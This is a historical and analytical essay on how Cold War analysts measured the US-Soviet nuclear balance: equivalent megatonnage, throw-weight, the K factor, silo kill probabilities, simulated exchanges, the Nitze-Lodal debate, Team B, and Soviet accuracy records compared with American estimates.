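The CIA named two further weaknesses of EMT. One is that it does not capture the full capability of weapons of 100 kilotons or less. The formula is based on blast, but other effects of these weapons do more to determine the area in which people would die. The Poseidon's warheads, at roughly 40 to 50 kilotons each, made up two thirds of all American missile warheads in 1976. EMT was least reliable for this warhead, the most common in either force, and probably undervalued it.

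Going back to raw megatonnage doesn't solve the problem of effects other than blast either. Radioactive fallout depends on yield, but the Santa Fe Corporation pointed out that it also depends on how much of the yield comes from fission, the wind, where people live, and what shelter they have.

The other weakness is that the CIA's formula came from calculations of the best way to attack American cities. Calculations for Soviet cities would have given a different value, yet analysts used the American-city formula to score American weapons, which were meant for Soviet targets.

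The Santa Fe Corporation estimated that the Soviet Union could put more than half of the American population at risk with about 250 weapons, by aiming roughly four warheads of a megaton or more at each of 60 cities. The United States would have needed more than 1,000 weapons to attack half of the Soviet population. Part of this gap is due to the smaller American warheads, which EMT takes into account. But the study also showed that the American population was more concentrated in large cities, so equal EMT would not have put the two populations in equal danger.

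### The 400-megaton standard

Through the 1960s, American officials used EMT more to decide how much the United States needed than to compare the two countries. McNamara wanted a force that could destroy Soviet society even after a surprise attack, a capability he called assured destruction. In January 1965 he suggested that killing a quarter to a third of the population and destroying about two thirds of industry would be enough to deter any industrial nation. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Assured Destruction* (2011), he later lowered the figures to 20 to 25 percent of the population and half of industry.

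His Systems Analysis Office calculated what this would take. The State Department's *Editorial Note* gives the results that two of its former officials, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, later published:

| One-megaton equivalents delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 percent (about 37 million people) | 59 percent |
| 200 | 21 percent | 72 percent |

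The second hundred added only 6 percentage points to the deaths and 13 to the industrial damage, because the first hundred had already gone to the most valuable targets. Beyond 200, the returns diminished sharply. EMT corrects for diminishing returns within a single explosion but not across an attack, so a force with twice the EMT cannot do twice the harm. Leitenberg quotes an analyst named Foster, who criticizes summed measures in general for giving each additional unit the same value as the one before.

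By these estimates, 200 equivalent megatons would have met the lower standard. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001), McNamara's staff wanted bombers, land-based missiles and submarines each to be able to deliver the equivalent of 400 megatons, so that any one of the three would be enough if the other two failed.

The 400 refers to what would arrive in the Soviet Union after a Soviet attack, so it cannot be compared directly with the EMT of a whole arsenal. Still, the margin was large. In a September 1967 speech quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, McNamara said that the forces on alert alone carried more than 2,200 weapons averaging over a megaton, and that 400 of them would kill over a third of the Soviet population. In his fiscal 1968 budget memorandum, he expected the surviving bombers alone to be able to meet the entire requirement. If the standard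 was right, the Soviet Union could take the lead in EMT without making the United States any less able to retaliate, as long as enough American weapons survived.

But the assured-destruction standard was partly a tool for controlling the budget. After McNamara talked in 1962 about aiming at Soviet forces instead of cities, the Air Force's bomber and missile command asked for about 10,000 Minuteman missiles, and he wanted to know where the requests would stop. William Kaufmann, one of his main advisers, said in 1996 that assured destruction was primarily "a device to try to fend off the Air Force", and called it a "white lie". The percentages were a judgement about what would deter Soviet leaders and could not be calculated. The flattening of the damage estimates gave McNamara a better argument for limiting the number of missiles, but it did not show exactly what the limit should be.

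The Air Force had a different objection. General Russell Dougherty, a former head of the same command, said the command had always aimed to destroy the enemy's forces and had never targeted cities as such. For an attack on silos, a figure of 400 equivalent megatons was almost meaningless, because the result depended on accuracy as well as yield. Analysts therefore used the K factor instead.

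## Throw-weight

Throw-weight is the weight a missile can send toward its targets, whereas megatonnage and EMT measure the warheads it carries at the moment. The CIA counted the warheads, any decoys, and the last stage that releases them. The rocket stages underneath do not count, although they make up most of a missile's weight on the ground.

When the two governments limited throw-weight in the START treaty of 1991, they had to agree on what to weigh. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Throw-weight Protocol*, an American government commentary, explains the rules. The payload includes everything that separates from the final stage, even test instruments, but not the nose cover. The Soviets insisted on excluding the cover because it only protects the front of the missile on its way up through the atmosphere. Each type of missile counts at the greatest throw-weight it has shown in a flight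 test. For a new type, the figure must also be at least the weight the missile could carry 11,000 kilometres, or 9,500 kilometres for a submarine missile. The rule specifies a distance because a missile can carry more over a shorter range.

Several of the rules are meant to stop countries from hiding a missile's capacity. For example, a country could test a heavier load without having to declare it by adding ballast to a missile and dropping the ballast just before the engine shut down. The rules therefore count as payload anything that separates once the missile is within 1,000 metres per second of its final speed.

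### Four missiles

The State Department's *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2005) lists the total throw-weight of each type of missile still in service. The 500 Minuteman IIIs total 575 tonnes, or 1.15 each; the 140 SS-19s total 609, or 4.35 each; and the 110 SS-18s total 968, or 8.8 each. (The fact sheet prints 986 for the SS-18, but its column adds up only with 968.) The Soviet missiles listed are later versions of the ones that worried Washington in 1974. American estimates from the late 1970s put the SS-19 lower, at about 3.2 tonnes.

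The Soviet Union had retired the SS-9 long before START, so the treaty gives no throw-weight for it. The closest thing to a figure comes from Schlesinger. According to the OSD Historical Office, he told the National Security Council in 1974 that the SS-9 and the SS-18 each had eight times the throw-weight of the Minuteman III. He was nearly right about the SS-18, but that missile was newer and more capable, so the ratio is probably too high for the SS-9.

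| | Throw-weight | Relative to Minuteman III | Separately targetable warheads | Throw-weight per warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 1.15 tonnes | 1 | 3 | 0.38 tonnes |
| SS-19 | 4.35 tonnes | 3.8 | 6 | 0.73 tonnes |
| SS-18 | 8.8 tonnes | 7.7 | up to 10 | 0.88 tonnes |
| SS-9 | up to about 9 tonnes | up to 8 | 1 | up to about 9 tonnes |

An SS-9 has up to eight times the throw-weight of a Minuteman III but a third as many warheads.

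### Why weight stood for potential

The last column of the table shows why people feared Soviet throw-weight. The Soviet missiles used about twice as much weight per warhead as the Minuteman III, and the SS-9 used far more. If Soviet engineers learned to make warheads and guidance systems lighter, they could add warheads without building a bigger missile or digging a new silo. At the Minuteman III's weight per warhead, an SS-18 could carry 23 warheads.

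The CIA reported this concern in 1976 and gave two reasons throw-weight had become more important. MIRVs allowed a missile to use extra throw-weight to hit more targets, and under an agreement that limited launchers, building larger missiles would be one of the few ways left to expand a force.

The SS-18 developed roughly as expected. According to the Soviet records that Podvig used, one version carried a single 20-megaton warhead. The first MIRVed version in regular service carried eight warheads, four of 1 megaton and four of 0.4 megatons. A version that entered service in 1979 carried ten 0.5-megaton warheads on an almost unchanged frame, and the 1988 version carried ten 0.8-megaton warheads. The Congressional Budget Office called the combination of large Soviet missiles and MIRVs "particularly disquieting" in *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978).

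Throw-weight was a good predictor of warhead numbers, since Soviet ICBM warheads roughly tripled between 1976 and 1985. But the warheads also had to be accurate to threaten American silos, and Podvig's evidence indicates that Soviet accuracy improved more slowly than American intelligence believed.

The United States could also build large missiles. Its Titan II could lift more than four times as much as a Minuteman, but the United States deployed only 54 of them. Schlesinger told the National Security Council that the United States had chosen small warheads to avoid threatening Soviet silos, and complained that the Soviets were not showing similar restraint.

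### Three possible limits

In the autumn of 1972, American officials worked out their positions for the second round of SALT in the Verification Panel, an interagency committee that Kissinger chaired. According to the OSD Historical Office, the panel considered three levels for an equal limit on throw-weight.

A throw-weight limit at the Soviet level would have been the easiest to negotiate. Kissinger thought it would stop further Soviet increases but be "of doubtful strategic value to the U.S." A limit at the American level would have required the Soviets to scrap the SS-9 and give up the replacement they were developing. An intermediate limit would have restricted the SS-9 somewhat and let the United States add throw-weight.

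At this stage Kissinger told Nixon that the Soviet advantage in throw-weight would become a real threat to the Minuteman force once the Soviets had MIRVs. He later settled on an "ideal limit" of 6.5 million pounds (about 2,950 tonnes) for each country, which would have let the United States keep its programmes and made the Soviets cut launchers, especially SS-9s. But he doubted that the chief American negotiator could get it.

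Officials from the Office of the Secretary of Defense argued in the panel that an accurate missile does not need a powerful warhead, and so in the end does not need much throw-weight. By the usual formula, a warhead that lands half as far from a silo needs only an eighth of the yield to do the same damage. They concluded that only a limit on accuracy would protect Minuteman permanently.

The same office asked for limits on throw-weight over the next two years. The two views are compatible, since a weight limit could still delay the threat while Soviet guidance was poor. But the Pentagon's own reasoning implied that its preferred measure would matter less over time.

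### Schlesinger's case

Schlesinger became Secretary of Defense in July 1973, after working for years on nuclear strategy at RAND, a research institute that advised the Pentagon. The Soviets tested their first MIRV that August. Schlesinger wanted what he called "essential equivalence", which included rough equality in throw-weight.

He did not insist on exact equality. One proposal from his team that autumn would have given each country 1,000 ICBMs with 3,000 warheads. The Soviet missiles would still have had 3 million pounds of throw-weight to the Americans' 1.7 million. But the Soviets would have had to get rid of 400 ICBMs and all their SS-9s, and put MIRVs only on their lighter missiles.

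Schlesinger worried about the Minuteman force in particular. The Air Force was installing a system that could retarget these missiles quickly by remote control, and he was counting on them for limited strikes that might end a nuclear war before it reached the cities. A few hundred heavy, accurate, MIRVed Soviet missiles could remove that option in one attack. According to the OSD Historical Office, the Defense Department never believed that the American deterrent as a whole was in danger.

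At a Pentagon breakfast on 30 August 1974, Kissinger asked whether the Americans could offer the Soviets more launchers in return for an American lead in MIRVed ones. "MIRV's are a lot of crap," Schlesinger answered. He gave the example of the Poseidon, which carried many warheads, but they were too weak and inaccurate to destroy a silo. Adding more of them would do nothing about the Soviet ICBMs that threatened Minuteman. The Poseidon accounted for most of the American lead in warheads, and Schlesinger considered those warheads almost useless for this purpose.

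He also thought he could get the Soviets to agree. If they refused, the United States would start a major building programme, and he believed Congress would pay for it.

### Kissinger's case

Kissinger doubted that the danger was so serious or that the remedy was available. If the bombers and submarines could survive an attack, he asked, "what difference does it make if the ICBMs are vulnerable?" He had some support in the military. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought in 1972 that a successful strike on Minuteman would be extremely difficult, and the Air Force, which owned the missiles, thought their vulnerability was, in the OSD Historical Office's words, "grossly overdrawn".

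He also expected Congress to cut the defence budget, so he doubted the threat of a build-up would impress Moscow. An agreement would have to use units the Soviets might accept. His staff preferred limits on launchers, MIRVed missiles and warheads. When the panel did discuss throw-weight, he asked for a way to translate it into limits on particular types of missile.

The government tried one compromise, an equal limit on the throw-weight of MIRVed missiles. The versions that the Pentagon and Kissinger's staff liked best set the limit for ICBMs at 1.3 million pounds, or about 590 tonnes. That was the throw-weight of the 550 Minuteman IIIs the United States already planned to have. A calculation with the START figures shows what each country could have deployed:

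| | Missiles within 590 tonnes | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| United States, all Minuteman III | 550 | 1,650 |
| Soviet Union, all SS-19 | about 135 | about 810 |
| Soviet Union, all SS-18 | about 67 | about 670 |

The limit was equal in pounds but would have allowed the United States at least twice as many MIRVed ICBM warheads as the Soviet Union, and four to eight times as many missiles to carry them. The Soviets rejected it at the summit of June and July 1974. They seem to have had little reason to accept, since they would have had to give up most of the programme they were about to deploy, while the Americans would have given up nothing they had planned for their ICBMs. Kissinger's complaint about negotiability therefore seems reasonable.

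Schlesinger's position was not always consistent either. In the autumn of 1974 he dismissed an extra 300 Soviet MIRVed ICBMs as strategically meaningless. Ford replied that he would gladly argue the point if he were the one with 300 more missiles. If the Soviet missiles were SS-19s, they would have had more than twice the throw-weight of the whole Minuteman III force.

The OSD Historical Office calls these arguments "frankly confusing" and blames Ford and Kissinger for failing to understand the Pentagon's position. This seems a little unfair to Kissinger. He understood that heavy missiles could threaten Minuteman, and had told Nixon so, but he did not think the United States needed Minuteman to deter an attack. Schlesinger explained the disagreement more clearly. He said that balance required equal numbers of launchers, but that stability, meaning that neither country would gain by striking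 first, also required limits on throw-weight and yield.

The Vladivostok ceilings left throw-weight unlimited. Doty's *Strategic Arms Limitation After SALT I* (1975) listed the throw-weight gap among the issues that the two countries had resolved by agreeing on equal numbers, though they had only agreed to stop arguing about it. Schlesinger would have preferred a limit but accepted the result with surprisingly little protest, pointing out that the agreement allowed the United States to increase its own throw-weight with new missiles if it needed to.

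### Adding the bombers

Estimates of the Soviet lead in throw-weight varied. *Time* put it as high as 120 percent. Edward Rowny, who represented the Joint Chiefs in the SALT delegation, recalled an advantage of about 3.5 to 1 in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' published interview, *Edward L. Rowny*. He mentioned it alongside a Soviet lead of 6,000 to 2,000 in ICBM warheads, so he was probably describing a later year and leaving out submarine missiles. Neither figure includes bombers, because throw-weight measures only what ballistic missiles can carry.

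The CIA got around this by using the weight of the weapons that a bomber would normally carry to intercontinental range. For the B-52G and B-52H, the newer American models, it assumed four bombs of 1,068 kilograms and six short-range missiles of 1,000 kilograms:

4 × 1,068 + 6 × 1,000 = 4,272 + 6,000 = 10,272 kilograms

By this method, one of these aircraft counts for more than an SS-18 and about as much as nine Minuteman IIIs. Seventy-five of them would equal the 1,000 American ICBMs in Schlesinger's 1973 proposal. The United States had several hundred B-52s and the Soviet Union had fewer bombers, so the method changed the totals greatly. The CIA found that the Soviets had held a wide lead in missile throw-weight since the late 1960s, but that the two countries had been in rough balance since the early 1970s if bomber payload was included.

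The sum mixes two kinds of weight. It includes only the payload that a ballistic missile's rocket stages deliver, but the full weight of a missile carried by a bomber, including its engine and fuel. The CIA credited the Soviet Bear bomber with a single missile of 11,364 kilograms, so a Bear with one weapon scores higher than a B-52 with ten. There is also a bias in the other direction, because throw-weight is supposed to be the most a missile can deliver, while the bomber figure is an average load. Kissinger's office had written that a B-52 could carry 20 short-range missiles, which would weigh about 20 tonnes, nearly twice the load the CIA assumed.

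The stronger objection is that a tonne on a bomber is worth less than a tonne on a missile, because the bomber arrives hours later and a defender may shoot it down. Some analysts objected to counting bomber weapons as warheads for the same reason.

The Congressional Budget Office expected bombers on alert to survive a Soviet attack and get through Soviet air defences for the foreseeable future, so counting their payload as zero would have been wrong. It also saw an advantage in their slowness. Bombers with accurate cruise missiles could attack Soviet silos in retaliation but would take too long to be much use in a surprise attack, so the Soviets would have less reason to fear them and strike first.

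Whether to include bombers depends on the question. Schlesinger asked whether Soviet missiles could destroy Minuteman in its silos, and the payload of a B-52 has no bearing on that. But people who used the missile figure to argue that the Soviet Union was stronger overall left out the bombers, the part of the American force with the largest payload.

### How much weight was enough?

Some analysts thought the argument over throw-weight was irrelevant. According to the CIA's summary of their view, more throw-weight does not help a country destroy its targets beyond a certain level.

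The United States had 1,054 missile silos. The Congressional Budget Office explained that an attacker could probably set off only one or two explosions at each silo, because the blast and debris from one warhead would tend to destroy others arriving nearby. Two warheads per silo comes to 2,108, which 211 SS-18s could carry at ten warheads each. In the same study, the office expected the Soviets to have 6,000 to 7,000 ICBM warheads eventually. On these numbers, the attack that Schlesinger feared would not have needed about two thirds of the warheads, and another million pounds of throw-weight would not have destroyed any more silos. Extra throw-weight would also have added little to the damage to cities, which McNamara's analysts had found levelled off after the first few hundred equivalent megatons.

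Leitenberg describes other critics who went further, including the physicist Richard Garwin and McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser. They held that the United States needed only to be certain it could destroy Soviet society in retaliation, so a Soviet lead in throw-weight of any size was unimportant as long as enough American weapons survived.

Defenders of the measure had two replies. The first was that the surplus would serve as a reserve. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense in 1972, warned Nixon that the Soviets "could raise the ante more times than we" in a series of limited attacks and still hold back enough to threaten American cities. Some analysts later tried to measure this reserve by adding up the throw-weight each country would have left after a first strike. The argument assumed, without evidence, that a nuclear war would proceed in stages, with leaders on both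 sides comparing what they had left.

The other reply, which is harder to dismiss, is Schlesinger's point that heavy warheads insured against missiles being less accurate in a war than in tests. A large warhead might destroy a silo even if it landed too far away for a small one to do so. An attacker unsure of his missiles' accuracy therefore had a use for more yield than the calculations required. The value of this insurance depended on how accurately Soviet missiles would land.

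## Accuracy, silo-killing power and simulated exchanges

Anyone who wanted to know whether Minuteman was in danger needed a measure that included accuracy as well as yield. The simplest was the K factor, which the CIA defined with the yield Y in megatons and the CEP in nautical miles:

K = Y^(2/3) / CEP²

The top of the fraction is proportional to the area a warhead's blast can cover, as in equivalent megatonnage. The bottom is proportional to the area over which warheads of that type scatter. Doubling the yield multiplies K by 2^(2/3), or about 1.59. Halving the CEP quadruples K, enough to offset an eightfold cut in yield.

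For the two sample missiles the calculation is:

| | Y^(2/3) | CEP² | K of each warhead | K of the missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-9 | 8.55 | 0.25 | 34.2 | 34.2 |
| Minuteman III | 0.342 | 0.0625 | 5.5 | 16.4 |

The SS-9 leads by about 2 to 1 per missile, or slightly less if its warhead was 20 megatons. Its lead in equivalent megatonnage was 5 to 1, so the Minuteman III's accuracy makes up for much of its smaller yield. On these figures, the 550 Minuteman IIIs score about 9,000 in total, compared with about 7,200 for the 210 SS-9s that carried the largest warhead in 1974.

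The CIA adjusted the formula in two ways to avoid giving too much credit to small or very accurate weapons. It raised yields below 0.2 megatons to the power 0.8 instead of 2/3, which cuts the score of a 50-kiloton Poseidon warhead by a third. It also capped every weapon's score at 148 units, which a one-megaton warhead reaches at a CEP of about 150 metres. A cap makes sense because landing closer adds nothing when a warhead is already almost certain to destroy its silo.

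### The chance of destroying a silo

K is only a score. To estimate how many silos an attack would destroy, analysts calculate each warhead's single-shot kill probability:

P = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

LR is the lethal radius, the distance within which the explosion would destroy the silo. If LR equals the CEP, P is 0.5, because half the warheads land inside the CEP. If LR is twice the CEP, P is 0.94. The formula assumes that the warheads scatter evenly around the target and that they all work.

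Bunn and Tsipis (1983), in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, worked through the case that worried Washington most, an attack on Minuteman by the improved SS-19. They assumed the silo could withstand 2,000 pounds per square inch (psi). A half-megaton warhead would have to explode within about 300 metres to destroy it, and the estimated CEP was 250 metres. The ratio of these distances is 1.2, its square is 1.44, and P is 63 percent. Two warheads that succeed or fail independently would have an 86 percent chance of destroying the silo. But some missiles would fail in flight, and with a reliability of 75 percent, each warhead's chance falls to 47 percent and the pair's to 72 percent. This is close to the figure the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave at the time.

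The formula also shows the problem with adding up K factors. For silos of a given hardness, the exponent is proportional to K. If two warheads attack the same silo, their exponents add, and so do their K factors. A force's total K therefore describes how well it would destroy a single silo if every weapon were aimed there. An attacker with a thousand silos to hit needs to spread its weapons out, and a very high K on one warhead does not help destroy the other 999 silos.

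### The CIA's counterforce index

The CIA had a second measure that dealt with this better. Its counterforce index estimated how many silos of 1,000 psi a country's ICBMs could destroy. The obvious method would be to add up the kill probabilities of all the warheads, but that would count large numbers of weak warheads that no commander would send against a silo. The CIA therefore counted only weapons that had at least an even chance of destroying a silo with no more than two shots:

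- If P is above 0.5, each weapon adds P to the index.
- If P is between 0.293 and 0.5, the weapons attack in pairs, and each pair adds 1 − (1 − P)².
- If P is below 0.293, the weapon adds nothing, because even two of them would have less than an even chance.

Because of the cut-off, a small change in kill probability can change the score sharply. With a kill probability of 0.30, 100 warheads form 50 pairs, each with a 51 percent chance of destroying a silo, and score 25.5. With a kill probability of 0.29, they score zero, although they would destroy nearly as many silos (24.8 on average). A smaller jump occurs at 0.5, where the score of 100 warheads rises from 37.5 to 50.

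This could matter for real forces. If we scale Bunn and Tsipis's lethal radius to a silo of 1,000 psi, a Minuteman III warhead with the sample figures has a kill probability of a little over 0.2, so all 1,650 warheads would score zero. With a CEP of a fifth of a mile instead of a quarter, they would be just above the threshold and together score more than 400. The CIA found that the United States had a large lead on the index and attributed the lead partly to the Minuteman III, so it must have thought the missile was more accurate than *Time* did.

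The CIA warned that the index could be misleading for past years, because the agency believed most Soviet silos were weaker than 1,000 psi. The index also counts every suitable warhead on one side, regardless of whether the other side has enough silos for them to target or whether those silos still hold missiles.

### Comparing what is left

An exchange calculation tries to answer those questions by simulating an attack. The steps are simple:

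1. Decide who strikes first and whether the victim launches its missiles before the warheads arrive.
2. Assign warheads to targets, and use the kill probability to estimate how many targets they destroy.
3. Subtract the missiles that the attacker has fired and the ones that the victim has lost.
4. Compare the remaining forces, using one of the static measures.

The result of a simulated exchange can reverse depending on which side strikes first. Leitenberg points out that the Soviet Union looked more vulnerable if the United States struck first, because so much of the Soviet force was in silos. If the Soviet Union struck first, that concentration became an advantage, because it had enough accurate ICBM warheads to send two against each American silo. The United States had too few to do the same to the larger number of Soviet silos.

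It also matters whether the last step compares the two sides by ratio or by difference. Suppose the Soviet Union has 300 SS-18s and 300 SS-19s, and the United States has 1,000 Minutemen. Using the throw-weights in the START treaty, and counting every Minuteman as a Minuteman III, the Soviets have 3,945 tonnes to the Americans' 1,150, a ratio of 3.4 to 1. The Soviets then fire 200 SS-18s, which carry 2,000 warheads, and destroy 72 percent of the Minutemen. This leaves them with 2,185 tonnes to the Americans' 322, so the ratio has doubled to 6.8 to 1, but their lead has fallen by a third, from about 2,800 tonnes to about 1,860. The attack paid off if the balance is measured as a ratio, but arguably not if it is measured as a difference.

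### Nitze and Lodal

Paul Nitze, who represented the Defense Department in the SALT talks until 1974, measured the nuclear balance in ratios. He published his argument in the journal *Foreign Affairs* in January 1976. The article is reprinted in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976), the record of a congressional hearing.

Nitze imagined a Soviet attack on American missiles that spared the cities. If the United States could reply against Soviet forces and the exchange ended roughly even, the Soviets would have no reason to start it. But if each round left the United States relatively weaker, the president would soon be able to threaten only Soviet cities, and the Soviets would still have enough weapons to destroy American cities in return. Nitze therefore thought the important measure was each country's "net surviving destructive capacity"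 after the first exchanges. He expected the Vladivostok limits to leave the Soviet Union with at least three times the American throw-weight in missiles, and at least twice as much with a generous allowance for bombers. According to *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, he included two charts of throw-weight ratios by his former assistant T. K. Jones, which projected an immense Soviet superiority within ten years.

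Nitze feared that the Soviets would take more risks in a crisis if both sides knew how a nuclear war would probably end, though he did not think they wanted one. His model was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He supposed that Soviet leaders had asked their generals how an exchange would turn out and had backed down because of the answer, but he admitted that he could not prove this. He also pointed to Soviet civil defence, which cost about a billion dollars a year, compared with 80 million in the United States. According to an estimate in a Soviet manual, evacuation and other civil defence measures would limit civilian casualties from a direct attack on the cities to 3 or 4 percent of the total population. Nitze proposed building many cheap shelters and moving a smaller number of missiles among them at random, so that an attacker would have to hit every shelter.

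Jan Lodal, who had worked on Kissinger's staff, replied in the April issue of the same journal. *Assuring strategic stability: an alternative view* (Lodal, 1976) borrowed Nitze's title and disputed how much the disparity in throw-weight mattered. The debate was prominent enough that the CIA referred readers of its November report to both articles. "Residual potential" became a common term for the throw-weight that each country would have left.

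Leitenberg divides Nitze's case into three claims: that the attack would work, that the United States would then be too afraid to retaliate, and that the Soviets could use that prospect for blackmail without ever attacking. Critics such as Garwin and Paul Warnke, a former Pentagon official, rejected all three. They doubted that the attack would succeed, and thought no Soviet leader could count on an American president doing nothing, whatever the state of Minuteman. Calculation can help test the first claim, but is of little help with the other two.

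### Submarines and bombers

The calculation changes most if it includes forces that were not in silos. In the example above, 100 B-52s that took off in time would carry about 1,030 tonnes by the CIA's method. That is three times the throw-weight of the surviving Minutemen, and including it cuts the Soviet lead from 6.8:1 to 1.6:1.

The effect is even larger when measured in warheads. If a surprise attack at the end of 1976 had destroyed every American ICBM, every submarine in port and every bomber not on alert, about half of the submarines would have survived at sea, with some 2,300 warheads. If about 30 percent of the bombers were on alert with 22 weapons each, as Norris and Cochran estimated, they would have carried another 2,500. The United States would still have had more warheads than the whole Soviet strategic force had before the war. The Poseidons at sea alone would have had 260 to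 300 equivalent megatons. McNamara's analysts had calculated that 200 would kill a fifth of the Soviet population if it all arrived. Podvig cites a 1980 American intelligence estimate that the submarines and bombers could destroy more than 70 percent of Soviet economic value.

The first of Nitze's two answers to this was that the surviving weapons were little use against silos, so the president could attack cities with them but could not reduce the Soviet reserve. This is true, but it matters only if the threat to attack cities no longer deters the Soviet Union.

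Nitze's second answer was that the threat would stop working if the Soviets evacuated their cities first. At a meeting in July 1976 with Jimmy Carter, then the Democratic candidate for president, he cited a study's calculation that by the mid-1980s American retaliation would kill only 4.5 percent of the Soviet population. According to *The Nitze Scenario*, Cyrus Vance and Harold Brown, who became Carter's Secretaries of State and Defense, objected that this was a worst case based on questionable assumptions about civil defence and American targeting. Such assumptions seem to account for most of the gap between 4.5 percent and McNamara's 21 percent. A successful evacuation would also have given the Americans days of warning, in which they could have put more bombers on alert and sent more submarines to sea, so the low death toll is hard to combine with a surprise attack.

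### Two warheads per silo

Most simulated attacks sent two warheads to each silo, to make up for misses and failures. But the first explosion can destroy the second warhead, an effect that intelligence analysts called fratricide. According to the CIA, analysts in 1976 had only recently begun to appreciate this problem.

Bunn and Tsipis explain why an attacker cannot avoid this by changing the timing of the two warheads. If both arrive together, radiation from the first to explode destroys the other. If the second arrives several seconds later, it meets a fireball and an updraft strong enough to hold up a two-ton boulder. Large debris can take 20 minutes to fall. After ten minutes the clouds from neighbouring silos have merged into a blanket of dust, and a warhead that enters it at six kilometres per second may lose its accuracy or burn up. But if the attacker waits for the dust to clear,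 the defender can launch the missiles that survived the first wave, which rise slowly enough that the dust does them little harm.

Bunn and Tsipis then changed their assumptions one at a time, by amounts that they considered modest, to see how the attack would suffer:

| Assumption | Minuteman silos destroyed |
|---|---|
| Original attack | 72 percent |
| Silos 20 percent harder than expected | 68 percent |
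| Reliability 10 percent lower | 67 percent |
| CEP 10 percent larger | 66 percent |
| Effective yield 25 percent lower | 66 percent |
| Fratricide in the second wave | 65 percent |
| Fratricide, and a quarter of the Minutemen launched between the waves | 56 percent |
| The five separate problems together, with no launches | 45 percent |

Sending a third warhead to each silo would raise the last figure only to 57 percent. The Soviets would use 1,000 more warheads to destroy about 250 American ones.

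The 45 percent figure assumes that everything goes wrong at once, which Bunn and Tsipis agreed was unlikely. Some of the estimates could also be wrong in the attacker's favour. But Bunn and Tsipis argued that a government risking its own destruction would have to plan for the bad case, whereas American calculations were usually based on a good case for the attacker. Some errors would also affect many warheads in the same way. If the Soviets had the wrong position for one silo, they would probably have the wrong position for its neighbours, and the errors would not average out over 2,000 warheads. No silo had ever been exposed to a nuclear explosion, even in a test.

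Nitze's result does not hold at the lower figure. If the 200 SS-18s in the earlier example destroy only 45 percent of the Minutemen, the ratio of remaining throw-weight is 3.5 to 1, almost exactly what it was before the attack. The Soviets would therefore gain nothing by attacking, even in throw-weight, the measure that favoured them most.

Soviet ICBMs would take about half an hour to arrive, so the United States could launch its own missiles on warning, and the Soviet warheads would hit empty silos. A false alarm could start a war, so the United States could not comfortably rely on launching on warning, but a Soviet planner could not be sure that it would wait.

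Garwin thought the silos could be protected cheaply. In a paper that the Joint Committee on Defense Production also printed, he argued that an accurate warhead would probably need a contact fuze, since the Americans could jam a radar fuze and a pressure fuze was too imprecise. He proposed planting rows of thin steel rods, seven feet long, around each silo. A warhead would hit a rod so fast that it would break up before exploding. The steel would cost about $60,000 per silo. Garwin conceded that the Soviets could clear the rods with an earlier explosion, though that would bring back the problem of fratricide. He was surprised that the Pentagon showed so little interest in such devices after worrying about Minuteman since 1969.

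### Team B and the window of vulnerability

In 1976 the director of the CIA, George H. W. Bush, let a panel of outsiders write a competing estimate of the Soviet Union from the same intelligence the government's analysts used. The panel, called Team B, included Nitze. Its final report, written by the historian Richard Pipes, concluded that the Soviets rejected mutual deterrence and wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. Someone leaked the report to the press soon after Carter won the election.

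Team B also challenged the official estimate of Soviet accuracy. According to Podvig, the intelligence agencies thought in 1974 that the first Soviet MIRVed missiles had a CEP of about 470 metres, and that a better generation might achieve 280 metres in the early 1980s. After 1976 they generally assumed about 400 metres for the first generation. The revision raised the K factor by nearly 40 percent, but Podvig does not think it would have changed the overall picture by itself.

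In October 1977, the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19. American analysts apparently took these for the generation they had expected to appear several years later, and credited them with a CEP of 220 to 280 metres. By the end of the decade, people commonly claimed that the Soviets would soon be able to destroy about 90 percent of American ICBMs with only 210 of their own 1,400. Sending two warheads to each American silo would take 210 SS-18s.

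The 90 percent figure is harder to justify. With Bunn and Tsipis's figures, two warheads per silo would destroy 86 percent of the silos even if none failed. If a quarter of the missiles failed, reaching 90 percent would require a CEP of about 160 metres, which is more accurate than even the American estimates. A 1978 intelligence estimate projected that no more than about 17 of 1,000 Minutemen would survive in 1988. But a failure rate of 15 percent would leave more than 20, even if every working warhead landed exactly on its silo.

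The period of danger was supposed to last from the early 1980s until the United States could deploy new missiles later in the decade. Nitze and the Committee on the Present Danger, a group that campaigned for higher defence spending, called attention to this threat, which became known as the "window of vulnerability". The threat was an important argument for the MX, a large new American ICBM with ten warheads. In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft concluded that a disarming attack was virtually impossible, because the submarines and bombers would survive, and recommended putting the MX in existing Minuteman silos. Bunn and Tsipis calculated that this would make the silos a better target, because the Soviets could use 200 warheads, half of them very large, to destroy 77 of 100 MX missiles and the 770 warheads on them.

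### What the Soviet records show

Podvig checked the American estimates against the Soviet records in Kataev's papers. Soviet planners put the CEP of the improved missiles at 350 to 400 metres, and the SS-17 test results he reproduces show about 400.

| | American estimate | Soviet records |
|---|---|---|
| First MIRVed missiles (from 1974) | 470 metres, later 400 | 650–700 metres |
| Improved versions (from 1979) | 220–280 metres | 350–400 metres |
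| New SS-18 and silo-based SS-24 (from 1987–88) | | 220 metres |

At the midpoints, the American estimate for the improved missiles was 250 metres and the Soviet figure was 375. Because K depends on the square of the CEP, the Americans overstated K by a factor of (375/250)², or 2.25. For the first generation the error was larger, a factor of about three at a CEP of 400 metres. The official estimate was already too high before 1976, and the revision that followed Team B's challenge increased the error.

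The Soviet numbers are somewhat uncertain because the documents record the maximum error, which Podvig divided by 2.3 to get the CEP. The tests also covered about 6,300 kilometres, while a flight to the American missile fields would have been 8,000 to 9,000, so the real accuracy was probably somewhat worse. Podvig notes that in 1985 American analysts corrected their estimate for the SS-19 to 0.21 nautical miles, or about 390 metres, which agrees well with the Soviet records.

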